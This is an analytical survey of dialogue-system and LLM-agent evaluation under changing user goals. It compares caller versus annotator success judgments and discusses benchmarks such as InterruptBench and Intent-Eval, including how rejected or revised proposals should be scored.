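NIST later compared callers' answers to the question "Were you able to complete your entire task?" with the annotators' judgments. Sanders, Le and Garofolo (2002), in *Effects of Word Error Rate in the DARPA Communicator Data*, found that the gap lay mostly in calls with many recognition errors. In a second round of data collection in 2001, a rise of ten percentage points in the word error rate went with a fall of 6.7 points in completion as judged by annotators, but only 4.7 points as judged by callers. (For some early calls, NIST had to use the annotators' judgment in both figures, which probably makes the gap look smaller than it was.)

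Sanders and colleagues attribute the difference to unknown factors. Some callers may have settled for another trip after being misheard and reported success, where an annotator comparing the outcome with the original task would not. Others might have reported success because they didn't notice a wrong date.

There is some evidence that callers were too generous in judging their own success. Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, examined each caller's first trip in 2000, which should have been the easiest. Annotators gave it an unusually low completion rate, but callers reported completing it about as often as the other trips. Sanders and Le prefer the annotators' measure because it applies the same criteria to every caller and correlates more strongly with other measures, including satisfaction.

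### How often callers depart from the assigned task

In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues at Cambridge measured the disagreement on a larger scale, because they were using callers' ratings to train a system. They recruited 252 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, who made 2,960 calls over 24 days to a phone guide to Cambridge restaurants, pubs and bars. A typical task was to find a pub that allows children and has a TV, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of each call, the caller pressed 1 if they believed they had fulfilled the assigned task and 0 if not.

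The system began by choosing its actions at random and learned from these ratings after every call. For comparison, the researchers also collected calls to a system that kept acting at random and to one they had trained with a user simulator. They counted a task as fully complete only if the system provided everything the assigned task specified.

| System | Calls | Caller reported success | Task fully complete | Incomplete tasks that callers rated successful |
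|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 114 | 36.3% | 17.7% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 2,960 | 76.9% | 53.8% | 57% |
| Trained with a simulator | 466 | 85.7% | 63.7% | 68% |

For the learning system, the share of calls that callers reported as successful was 23 percentage points higher than the share that completed the assigned task. The two measures disagreed on an even larger share of individual calls, because some callers reported failure after completing the task. In a set of 1,952 calls, the measures agreed on 1,362, or about 70%.

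Gašić and colleagues mostly blame the ratings. They argue that callers forget or confuse what the task required, and that once a system behaves sensibly, people find it hard to tell success from failure and tend to report success. This would explain why callers rated 26% of incomplete tasks as successful with the random system but 68% with the simulator-trained one.

But the assigned task may also be at fault. A caller who forgets to ask for the postcode, but gets everything they did ask for, has a good reason to press 1, yet the task counts as incomplete. As a system improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so calls like this make up more of the remaining failures. The figures in the table are compatible with this explanation. The share of all calls that were incomplete but rated successful stayed fairly steady, at about 21% with the random system, 26% with the learning system and 25% with the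 simulator-trained one, even though the three systems differed greatly in quality.

*Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015), a later paper from the same laboratory, supports the second explanation. It reports that paid callers have no real need for the information and often fail to follow the assigned goal exactly. The check against the task then records a failure even though the system may have provided everything the caller asked for. The paper puts the frequency at 20% or more. Neither paper separates callers who forgot a detail from callers who decided they wanted something else. Forgetting is probably much more common, because these callers were never going to visit the pub.

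### Discarding the calls where the two measures disagree

The Cambridge researchers usually dealt with this by keeping only the calls in which the caller's rating agreed with the check against the assigned task. Gašić and colleagues trained one system on all 1,952 calls and another on the 1,362 in which the two agreed. The second system did clearly better in tests with simulated users. *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management* (2016) describes the same filter in a later experiment with Mechanical Turk callers.

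The filter is expensive. Su and colleagues had to collect about 850 calls to obtain 500 that they could use. It also treats changes of mind oddly. Suppose a caller starts with the assigned request, changes a detail on purpose, and rates the call by what they wanted at the end:

| What the system does | Check against the assigned task | Caller's rating | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the change | Failure | Success | Discarded |
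| Keeps to the original request | Success | Failure | Discarded |
| Satisfies neither version | Failure | Failure | Kept as a failure |

A system trained on the remaining calls never receives a reward for following a caller's change of mind. Its training data includes calls with a changed goal only when the system failed at both the original goal and the new one. The test with simulated users wouldn't reveal this weakness if those users kept to their original goals. When a caller merely forgot the postcode, however, the filter works as intended and prevents an undeserved penalty.

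To avoid relying on the assigned task, Su and colleagues trained a neural network to judge success from the caller's and the system's actions at each turn and the system's running estimate of what the caller wanted. The training examples came from simulated users, who told the system every part of their goal. In these conversations, the system met the assigned goal exactly when it provided everything the user asked for. The network could therefore learn to recognise when a system had provided everything requested, and then judge conversations with people whose goals nobody had recorded.

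On simulated conversations, the network's predictions matched the known outcome more than 93% of the time after training on 18,000 examples. Su and colleagues then used its predictions to train a dialogue system on 500 real calls, without discarding any. Callers reported success in 89.5% of test calls with this system, compared with 84.9% for one trained on filtered calls. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the difference is weak evidence that the new method is better, but it suggests that knowing the assigned task was unnecessary. Su and colleagues left the check against the assigned task out of this final comparison because it could be misleading when callers didn't follow their instructions.

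The network's training also limits how well it can score calls in which the user changes the request. A network trained on users with fixed goals has had few or no examples of a caller replacing one request with another, and Su and colleagues did not test the network separately on such calls.

### When a fixed goal is a reasonable standard

Because the evaluator fixes the opening request in advance, a system cannot raise its score by steering callers to easier trips, and other laboratories can reuse the scenarios and answer keys later. The check also takes little work when a program can compare the venue and details a system gave with a stored task, although the Communicator evaluation still needed people to classify each call.

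Callers can be asked to judge success instead, but besides being too generous, they may not know what the question covers. In the 2001 Communicator evaluation, callers were unsure whether their "entire task" included the hotel and rental car as well as the flight. NIST had to rewrite the instructions partway through, and Sanders and Le did not trust the answers given before then.

These advantages are strongest when recruited callers have little personal interest in the outcome. Most departures from the scenario are then likely to be slips, and if slips are about equally common with every system, they lower all the scores without changing the ranking much. The standard is weakest for the callers an assistant is built to serve, because their plans can change for good reasons. A developer who tunes a system to score well on the first request will train it to resist those changes.

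With such callers there is also no scenario to check against. *DARPA Communicator Evaluation* (Walker, Rudnicky and colleagues, 2002) describes a 2001 round in which frequent travellers were asked to plan trips they really intended to take. These trips accounted for 694 of the round's 1,242 calls. After each call, a survey asked the travellers what their task had required and whether they had completed it, and the researchers derived a three-level completion score from the answers. A traveller who had wanted a hotel at the start but decided during the call to stay with a friend could leave the hotel out of the survey. The researchers would then score the call against the traveller's final goal.

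## What happens when success is judged against the final goal?

In the 2001 Communicator round, researchers learned each frequent traveller's final goal only from a survey after the call. More recently, benchmark designers have chosen the final goal first. They take a task with a known answer, make it the end of the conversation, and invent earlier messages that lead up to it. A program can then check the assistant's last answer the same way it would check the original task.

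### Building a conversation backwards

Tack and colleagues designed their version of this method to work on any benchmark whose answers can be checked automatically. They applied it to four: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIRD-SQL (questions to turn into database queries), BrowseComp+ (research questions that need many searches) and SWE-bench Verified (real problem reports from Python software projects, with tests to check whether a fix works).

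GPT 5.1, a language model, first splits the original question into a function and its arguments. For example, one BrowseComp+ question asks for the name of an ancient village that belongs to a National Historic Landmark. The landmark dates to A.D. 1350, has a trail 1,100 to 1,500 feet long, and lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. The function is to name the village, and the arguments are the three clues about the landmark. The function, the arguments and the known answer together form the final goal.

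GPT 5.1 then writes material for the earlier turns. For a revision, it replaces one value with a plausible wrong one, such as 1400 for 1350, so that the simulated user can start with the wrong date and correct it later. For a switch, it writes an earlier task that could lead naturally to the final one, such as asking how long the trail is at a landmark near Santa Fe. Each earlier task shares some details with the next, and there can be more than one. Reveals need no new material because the simulated user can hold back some of the original clues.

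Next, a program schedules these events. A conversation with g switches and p revisions needs at least 1 + g + p turns, one for the opening request and one for each switch or revision. Any spare turns go to reveals. The main experiment uses two events of each kind, for six transitions in up to seven turns. A wrong value must appear before its correction, and the user must finish describing one task before moving to the next. By the last turn, the user has stated every original clue and corrected every wrong one. The program writes the user's messages by joining the new details to stock phrases, and for BrowseComp+ a language model rewords them to sound more natural.

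The invented material must not change the final answer. GPT 5.1 checks that the extracted question has the same answer as the original, that each wrong value differs from the right one in only one place, and that adding details from an earlier task to the final task does not change the answer. Tack and colleagues discard examples that fail.

When success is judged against the final goal, the benchmark's original checker scores only the assistant's last answer. In a conversation about the village, an assistant could make up the trail's length and still pass.

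### How much accuracy the models lost

Tack and colleagues gave nine models the same questions both in a single message and spread over a conversation with six transitions. They used 200 questions from GSM8K, 100 each from BIRD-SQL and BrowseComp+, and 50 from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with the single-message result first.

| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
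|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
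| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

In mathematics, every model got at least 95% of the problems right in a single message and lost between 16 and 22 points in conversation. Losses on the other benchmarks varied much more.

Conversation length doesn't seem to be the cause of the lower scores. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0% on GSM8K with one transition of each kind over four turns. It scored 87.5% when the user only repeated earlier messages in three additional turns, but 82.0% when those turns were used for a second transition of each kind. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on a different set of 125 tasks. The average score was 0.778 when the model received the final goal in a single message, 0.734 when the user stated it at the start of a long conversation and never changed it, and 0.469 when the goal changed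 during an equally long conversation.

### Why three models scored zero

On SWE-bench Verified, the scores of GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Confusion about the user's goal is unlikely to explain failure on all 50 problems, since a confused model would probably still fix a few. Tack and colleagues point to their test's limit of 100 tool calls per turn, such as opening a file or running a test. Agents like GPT 5.1 used all 100. Fewer than 4% of calls ran code or applied edits, and the rest were for searching and reading. The next message arrived only when the agent submitted its work, so an agent that ran out of calls early may never have reached the final request.

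Tack and colleagues also raised the limit to 200 calls for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which hit it more often, but kept it at 100 for GPT 5.1. With the higher limit, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 76%, the same as in a single message. The 76-point gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT 5.1 therefore partly reflects their different limits.

GPT 5.1 scored 62% when the conversation contained only two revisions and 50% when it contained only two reveals. It scored zero in every condition with a switch, where the user asked for other programming work first. Those zeros are correct because GPT 5.1 never delivered working code for the final request, but they are poor evidence that it misunderstood what the user wanted.

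### Which transitions do the damage

Tack and colleagues also tested the transitions separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5, in percent.

| Before the final answer | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (single message) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
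| Two revisions and two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions, the clearest case of a user changing their mind, did little harm to scores. GPT 5.5 lost two to four points on three of the benchmarks and gained four on SWE-bench Verified, where four points is two problems. Most of the loss in mathematics came from switches.

Tack and colleagues conclude that switches are consistently the hardest transition. That holds for GSM8K and BIRD-SQL, but on the other two benchmarks GPT 5.5 lost more from reveals, which don't change the goal. On BrowseComp+ it also scored 11 points higher with all three kinds of transition than with reveals alone, which is hard to explain if every added transition makes the task harder. The samples are small, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

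Later results also suggest that models don't always do worse when they learn details gradually. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 30 web tasks, once with all the requirements in the first message and once with some added along the way. Across all model-task pairs, 32% of scores rose when the requirements came gradually, 28% fell and 40% stayed the same.

A model can give a wrong final answer because it misjudged the current goal, or because it knew the goal but failed to carry it out. Tack and colleagues tested the first possibility by having GPT 5.1 describe the user's current goal after each turn of the GSM8K conversations. A second model judged 96% of the descriptions correct with two revisions but only 82% with two switches. On BIRD-SQL with switches, restating the full current goal in every message after the first raised GPT 5.5's score from 65%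 to 75%, compared with 80% for a single message. Misjudging the goal therefore explains perhaps two-thirds of the loss in that case.

In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, supplying the exact final goal just before the answer raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.549, still far below the 0.778 average for a single message. Outdated messages seem to interfere even when the model is given the correct goal.

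### Interrupting an agent partway through

Tack and colleagues' simulated user waits for the assistant to finish each turn. In Zou and colleagues' benchmark, InterruptBench, the user interrupts the agent while it is still working. It uses 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, an existing set in which an agent clicks and types in working copies of a forum, a code-hosting site, a map, an online shop and the shop's management pages.

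This benchmark also starts from tasks with known answers. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each task in three ways, each with an opening request and a later message that restores the original task. The opening request omits a detail in the addition version, contains a wrong detail in the revision version, and contains an extra detail in the retraction version. In one map task, the user asks to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, a Pittsburgh art site. One agent changed the starting point on the map, recalculated both routes and reported the right difference. Another left the old starting point in the form and answered from the old route.

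Zou and colleagues first run the agent on the opening request and count its actions. They then replay the first 60% of that run and deliver the new message. If the original run took ten actions, the message arrives after the sixth. The agent continues from there, and the checker compares the outcome with the final goal.

They report success as a curve:

SR(k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ 𝟙[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks, and τᵢ is the number of actions the agent takes after the interruption to achieve the final goal of task i. The term 𝟙[τᵢ ≤ k] is 1 if the agent achieves that goal within k actions and 0 if it takes longer or never succeeds. For example, if an agent completes three tasks in 3, 8 and 12 actions and fails a fourth, SR(5) is 25%, SR(10) is 50% and SR(30) is 75%.

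With additions, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% within ten actions and 55% within 30. The other models' curves also flattened after about ten actions, so an agent that hadn't adapted by then rarely did later.

### What the agents achieved without the update

Some agents might reach the final goal without responding to the update. To find out how often, Zou and colleagues also scored runs against the final goal when the agent never received the update. The success rates below are calculated from their published counts of successful tasks. In each pair, the first rate is without the update and the second is with it.

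| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Pass rates without the update are lowest for revisions because a result that fits the mistaken opening request can't also fit the corrected one. An agent can pass only by luck, through a lenient check, or by making an error that happens to cancel out the user's mistake.

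For retractions, an agent can pass by overlooking the extra condition or by finding a result that satisfies both versions. Opus 4.5 passed in one of these ways on 50 of the 165 tasks. This is surprising because Zou and colleagues required every update to change the right answer and checked the tasks by hand. Some retractions probably mattered less than they intended.

With the update, Opus 4.5 succeeds in 52% to 55% of tasks for all three kinds of change, but the update raised its success rate by 52 points for revisions and only 21 for retractions. An evaluator who saw only the runs with the update would credit the agent with adapting to retractions in many tasks where it would have succeeded anyway.

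The comparison also explains an apparent conflict between the two benchmarks. Tack and colleagues found that accuracy falls as transitions accumulate, while Zou and colleagues found that success rises with updates in a separate test with up to three per task. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 5% of tasks with no updates, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. The agents in that test start without information they need, and each update supplies some of it, so the results show how much the updates help. Tack and colleagues instead compare each conversation with a single message that contains everything, which measures how much worse the model does than if the user had known what to ask for at the start.

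### Does the timing of the interruption matter?

Zou and colleagues repeated the test with interruptions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the original run. Opus 4.5 did better with later interruptions, rising from 47% at the earliest point to 57% at the latest, while DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from 30% to 24%. They conclude that large models can reuse their earlier work and smaller ones have trouble moving on from it. The evidence for this is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models, also did slightly worse with late interruptions. The published figures for Haiku 4.5 are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3.1 at three of the four points, which looks like a copying error.

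A fixed percentage may also interrupt different agents at different stages of the work. At InterruptBench's 60% mark, one agent might still be searching while another is about to submit its answer. In *DynaRev*, the update arrives when the agent reaches a defined stage of the task, such as having seen the first search results. Measured against the length of the same agent's run on the opening request alone, that stage came 57% of the way through on average, close to InterruptBench's 60%, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. The median gap between the earliest and latest agents on the same task was 36 points.

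### What a correct ending leaves out

Judging success against the final goal is attractive because it reflects what the user ultimately asked for and is easy to check. Tack et al. and Zou et al. could reuse existing answers and tests without labelling every turn. As with tau-bench, an assistant can't raise its score by steering the user towards an easier goal.

However, a user who restates the whole goal at the end can undermine the test. Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent on 100 tasks involving deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings. When the goal changed during the conversation, the agent's average score was 0.103 lower than when it received the final goal directly. The gap disappeared when the simulated user ended by restating the whole goal, because the agent no longer had to work out which earlier requests still counted.

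Scoring only the final goal also ignores how well the assistant served the earlier ones. Someone who asks about the trail and then about the village wanted both answers, and may have used the first to plan a walk. Tack and colleagues accept this limitation because scoring only the final goal makes the method easy to apply to many benchmarks.

Scoring only the final answer is a bigger problem when developers use the score for training. In a small experiment, Tack and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their GSM8K conversations. Its accuracy on conversations with a changing goal rose from 64% to 76%, with no loss of accuracy on single messages. But the training treated every reply in a conversation as correct if the last answer was right, so it could reward a wrong answer to an earlier question.

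### The cost of undoing work

A change of goal can also make completed actions wrong. In the earlier restaurant example, suppose the assistant had already booked a table for four when the user mentioned a fifth guest. It would have to change the booking, or cancel it and make another. If it booked a table for five but didn't cancel the first booking, it would still pass a check that looked only for the new one. Tau-bench would catch the leftover booking because it compares whole databases. Checks that look only at an agent's final answer are weaker still. *UndoBench* (2026) warns that they can pass an agent that repeats a completed transaction, such as a charge to an account, and fail one that stops safely.

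Zou and colleagues avoid most of this problem by design. They describe their interruptions as "informational" and state that these do not invalidate the agent's earlier progress. That is not strictly true of the map task, where the agent had to replace its starting point and recalculate the routes, but correcting a form takes only a few clicks. SR(k) counts those clicks as actions, but it cannot record a cancellation fee or an email that someone has already read.

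Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose measuring these costs directly. They divide an agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating one is exactly reversible. The agent can cancel a booked ticket, but only by paying a fee. A settled payment may be impossible to undo. The cost of adapting to a change is then the cost of repairing earlier actions plus the cost of the work the agent throws away:

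adaptation cost = C_comp + C_waste

In one set of tests, the user's change contradicted something the agent had already done. One method kept the work before the first conflicting action and redid the rest, while another started over. The results were about equally good, so a score based on the final goal would rate the two methods about the same, even though the first threw away only about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

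The waste can be large even when every action is reversible. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, simulated changes to travel-planning tasks and found that redoing work that was still valid made up 43% of the effort of starting again after a typical change.

Restarting can also lower the final score if it uses up the agent's step budget. When *DynaRev* reset the browser after each update, the average share of requirements met fell from 0.647 to 0.586, and the average run grew from 50 to 60 steps out of a maximum of 100. With a larger budget, the agent might have met as many requirements as before, and the final-goal score would then not have reflected the wasted work.

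## What if the user proposes a change and then rejects it?

Suppose the user who booked the restaurant asks, "What about eight o'clock instead?" and then adds, "No, leave it." The goal is still a table at 19:00, so the assistant doesn't need to change the booking. But the most recently mentioned time is 20:00, so a scorer who fills each slot with the newest value would mark the correct booking as wrong.

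To avoid this, the scorer has to record both each value and what the user decided about it. Some tests of changing goals don't need that record. In a stress test from *Found in Conversation* (2026), for example, the simulated user gives a false value and later corrects it. An assistant that always used the newest value would handle that user correctly, but it would book a table at the wrong time for a user who proposed a new time and then rejected it.

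### One proposal, two decisions

Chen and colleagues built Intent-Eval, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish between what a user has mentioned and what currently applies. It has 414 tasks in four domains: 104 require calls to software tools (Actions), 100 ask for a program (Code), 107 ask for a database query (Database) and 103 are school mathematics problems (Math). A simulated user reveals each task piece by piece.

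In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions weighing 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and the assistant must work out the cost. Once the user has mentioned the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

- Original: the user goes straight on to the weight and the price.
- Neutral: the user first asks two questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation.
- Retained: the user suggests two bags, then tells the assistant to ignore the revision.
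- Revised: the user suggests two bags, then accepts the change.

The right answer is 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300 in the first three versions and 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150 in the last. Retained and Revised contain the same proposal, and the user's message accepting or rejecting it never repeats the number. An assistant that always adopted the newest value would pass Revised and fail Retained, and one that never updated anything would do the opposite.

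A benchmark therefore needs both versions. In the Code tasks, where the proposed change is a new name for the function, one model scored 99% in Original, 94% in Retained and 44% in Revised. If Chen and colleagues had tested only rejections, the model would have seemed almost unaffected by proposed changes.

Each task also has four single-message controls. One states only the original task, and another states only the revised task. The other two state the original task and the proposed change, followed by an acceptance in one and a rejection in the other.

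### What each comparison isolates

Chen and colleagues grade only the final reply. Eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.73% when given the original task in a single message. In conversation, they averaged 55.43% in the Original condition, 51.00% in Neutral, 49.88% in Revised and 47.37% in Retained.

Spreading the task over several messages causes by far the largest loss, 36.30 points, before anyone proposes a change. Neutral scores another 4.43 points lower. Its two questions introduce no new value and don't change the answer, so this drop comes from the extra conversation. Retained also adds two user messages, so Neutral is a fairer baseline for it than Original. Compared with Neutral, a rejected proposal lowers the score by 3.63 points, less than half of the 8.06-point gap between Retained and Original. An accepted proposal lowers it by 1.12 points.

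The single-message controls rule out some other explanations. Models averaged 91.73% on the original task and 90.85% when the revised task was stated directly, so the revised task is hardly more difficult. Adding a rejected proposal to the original task lowered the average to 84.21%, even though the models had no earlier replies of their own to confuse them.

The overall averages hide large differences between domains. These are the averages for the eight models, worked out from their published scores, in percent.

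| Domain | Single message | Original | Neutral | Revised | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Database | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Actions | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |

Most of the loss from extra conversation comes from Code, where the neutral questions lowered scores by 12 points. They didn't lower scores in Database. Rejected proposals show a different pattern. Compared with Neutral, Retained is nine points lower in Math and seven in Database, about level in Actions, and two points higher in Code. A rejected proposal is unlikely to help with programming, so the neutral questions in Code probably do some harm besides making the conversation longer. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 88% to 58% on Code after the neutral questions but only to 81% after a rejected change.

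The domain figures also reduce an apparent conflict with Tack and colleagues, who found that extra turns did not harm GPT 5.1 when the user only repeated earlier messages. Their test used school mathematics, and the neutral questions lowered scores by only two points in Intent-Eval's Math tasks.

### Rejected values in wrong answers

Chen and colleagues then looked at tasks that a model got right in Original and wrong in Retained. The ten models made 748 of these new errors, and 446 of the replies (59.63%) contained the rejected value. In one task, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposed raising Jairus's pay to $0.90 and then rejected it. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more than Jenny, when the correct difference is $6.

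In Revised, the leftover content is the old value, which the user had agreed to replace. It appeared in 201 of 649 new errors (30.97%). Chen and colleagues call the general pattern "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion".

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but incomplete. The automatic check searches the whole reply, including explanations and code comments, so it would also flag a reply that included "keeping four bags, not two" and then made an arithmetic mistake. Some of the 748 errors are probably also ordinary variation between runs. The published scores imply that about 345 answers changed in the other direction, from wrong in Original to right in Retained.

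A stricter check would look at what the assistant did. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) uses such a check for a related case, in which the user withdraws a requirement after it has been in force for a while. The simulated user asks for several extra helper functions in a program and later withdraws one of those requests. A checker then tests whether the finished program defines that function. A comment explaining the function's removal doesn't count against the model.

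When other messages separated the request from its withdrawal, Qwen3-8B still wrote the withdrawn function in 1.1% of programs with two such requirements and 40.3% with eight. The larger Qwen3-Max never did so in 600 programs. Intent-Eval shows a similar difference in mathematics, where Qwen3-8B fell from 64% in Original to 38% in Retained, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 65% in both.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that adding and then cancelling a requirement did not lower coding agents' average success rate across five programming tasks. The agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs when the user stated the final requirements once, and in 80.3% when the user had also added a temporary requirement and cancelled it. The agents read the whole history before starting work, so they had written no code for the temporary requirement.

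The averages hid some inconsistency. Of 100 sets of runs in which an agent succeeded with the plain statement, 35 included a failure with at least one of four equivalent histories. But repeating the requirements led to 19 failures, compared with 13 for cancellation. Each set also gave the agent four more chances to fail by bad luck, so cancelled requirements can explain only part of the 35.

### Repeated proposals

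A user may propose several changes and reject them all. Chen and colleagues tested this on 372 tasks, with up to four different proposals for the same requirement. For four of the smaller models, average accuracy fell from 47.58% with no proposals to 32.19% after the first rejection and 27.08% after the second, then levelled off, reaching 26.81% after the fourth. Four neutral messages lowered accuracy only to 39.45%, so most of the 20.77-point loss came from the proposals and rejections.

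Asking four pairs of neutral questions about the requirement after the user had decided lowered accuracy by another 2.72 points when the user had rejected the change and 3.50 points when the user had accepted it.

### Training models to follow the decision

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, Intent-OPSD, uses the fact that models do much better when they read a task in one message. It starts with two copies of the same model. The teacher, which never changes, reads the complete task as it stands after the user's decision: four bags after a rejection, two after an acceptance. The student reads the whole conversation and writes an answer. At each position in that answer, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity to minimise for one conversation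 is

L = (1/|y|) · Σₜ JS(pₜˢ, pₜᵀ)

where |y| is the length of the student's answer and pₜˢ and pₜᵀ are the student's and teacher's probabilities at position t. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they match.

Training raised the average score of four models over the four kinds of conversation from 40.31% to 51.12%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers raised it to 47.39%.

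The gain is smaller when the user rejects a change. Accuracy in Retained rose from 31.46% to 38.57%, slightly below the 39.13% reached with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy in Original rose from 46.10% to 59.42%, so the gap between them widened from about 15 points to 21. The method seems to help models assemble a task from scattered messages more than it helps them disregard a rejected idea.

Zhu tried keeping a written record instead. Adding one sentence saying that a requirement no longer applied reduced the share of programs with the withdrawn function from 13.5% to 8.7%, while adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length didn't. When a list of the current requirements replaced the conversation, none of the 378 usable programs contained the withdrawn function. However, 6.0% of the model's outputs with this method weren't valid code, compared with 0.2% normally.

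### Hints, conditions and open proposals

Intent-Eval's users are unusually easy to follow. Each proposal replaces one value with another, and the user always accepts or rejects it in the next message, with phrases such as "Ignore that revision." Users never respond with a third value, such as answering a suggestion of two bags with "maybe three". Chen and colleagues leave several interacting requirements and more varied users to future work.

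People often reject a proposal without saying no. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* (Walker, 1996) analysed calls to a radio programme about personal finance. When the host suggested putting $15,000 into a certificate lasting two and a half years, one caller answered, "Gee. Not at my age." A program that searched for an explicit refusal would miss this rejection.

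Acceptance can be even less visible. Walker argues that people working on a task together are expected to object as soon as they disagree, so a speaker can take the lack of an objection as agreement until something contradicts it. If an assistant offers a table at 20:00 and the user goes on to ask about parking, this rule would treat 20:00 as accepted. That is reasonable for following a conversation but risky when the assistant can spend the user's money, so a scorer could fairly require a clear yes before a booking. The rule also helps little when the user makes the suggestion, because the assistant's lack of objection doesn't show what the user wants.

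A remark that sounds like a proposal may not be one. Allen and Core (1997) separate remarks that only lay out an option from those that ask the listener to act in *Draft of DAMSL*, a manual for labelling dialogue. The wording alone often doesn't show which kind a remark is. For example, "Would you like to have some coffee?" can be an offer or a question (DialogBank, *ISO 24617-2 Annotation Guidelines*, 2015).

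Context can decide whether a remark counts as a proposal. In *An Empirical Investigation of Proposals in Collaborative Dialogues*, Di Eugenio, Moore and colleagues studied pairs of people choosing furniture on a shared budget. They count "I have a blue sofa for 300" as a proposal if the partner has already described the alternative, but only as information if nobody has mentioned a sofa yet. They also label a reply that leaves the decision open as "hold", though their annotators agreed less about responses to proposals than about the proposals themselves.

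A scorer could handle these cases by giving each suggested value a status. Wu and colleagues recommend something similar for coding agents, a ledger that marks requirements as active, superseded or cancelled, but they haven't tested it. For the restaurant booking, where 19:00 is in force, the scorer would need a few more categories:

| What the user says about 20:00 | Status | What the scorer could accept |
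|---|---|---|
| "What about eight? No, leave it." | Rejected | 19:00 |
| "I suppose eight is quieter." | Hint | 19:00, or a question about the time |
| "Make it eight if the terrace is free then." | Conditional | 20:00 if the terrace is free, otherwise 19:00 |
| "Maybe eight. I'll ask my sister." | On hold | Waiting, or a 19:00 booking the user can cancel for free |

For the conditional request, the scorer also needs to know whether the terrace was free. A benchmark with its own database can provide this information, as tau-bench does for its conditional instructions, but a transcript may not show it if the assistant never checked. If the assistant booked 19:00 without checking, the booking might be correct only by luck.

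Scoring should also distinguish between dropping an extra requirement and forbidding it, which aren't always the same. Zhu counts a leftover helper function as an error whenever no current requirement calls for it, although an unused function may do the user no harm. Booking the taxi that the restaurant user turned down would be a clearer failure, because the user would have to pay for it.

The hardest case is a conversation that ends before the user hears from the sister. If the scorer still treats 19:00 as the correct time, an assistant that correctly guessed 20:00 fails. If the scorer accepts either time, the assistant isn't penalized for guessing and has no reason to ask. Leaving the time out of the score avoids both problems, but the scorer can then judge only the other five slots and whether the assistant tried to find out which time was right.

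## Can the whole sequence of goals be scored?

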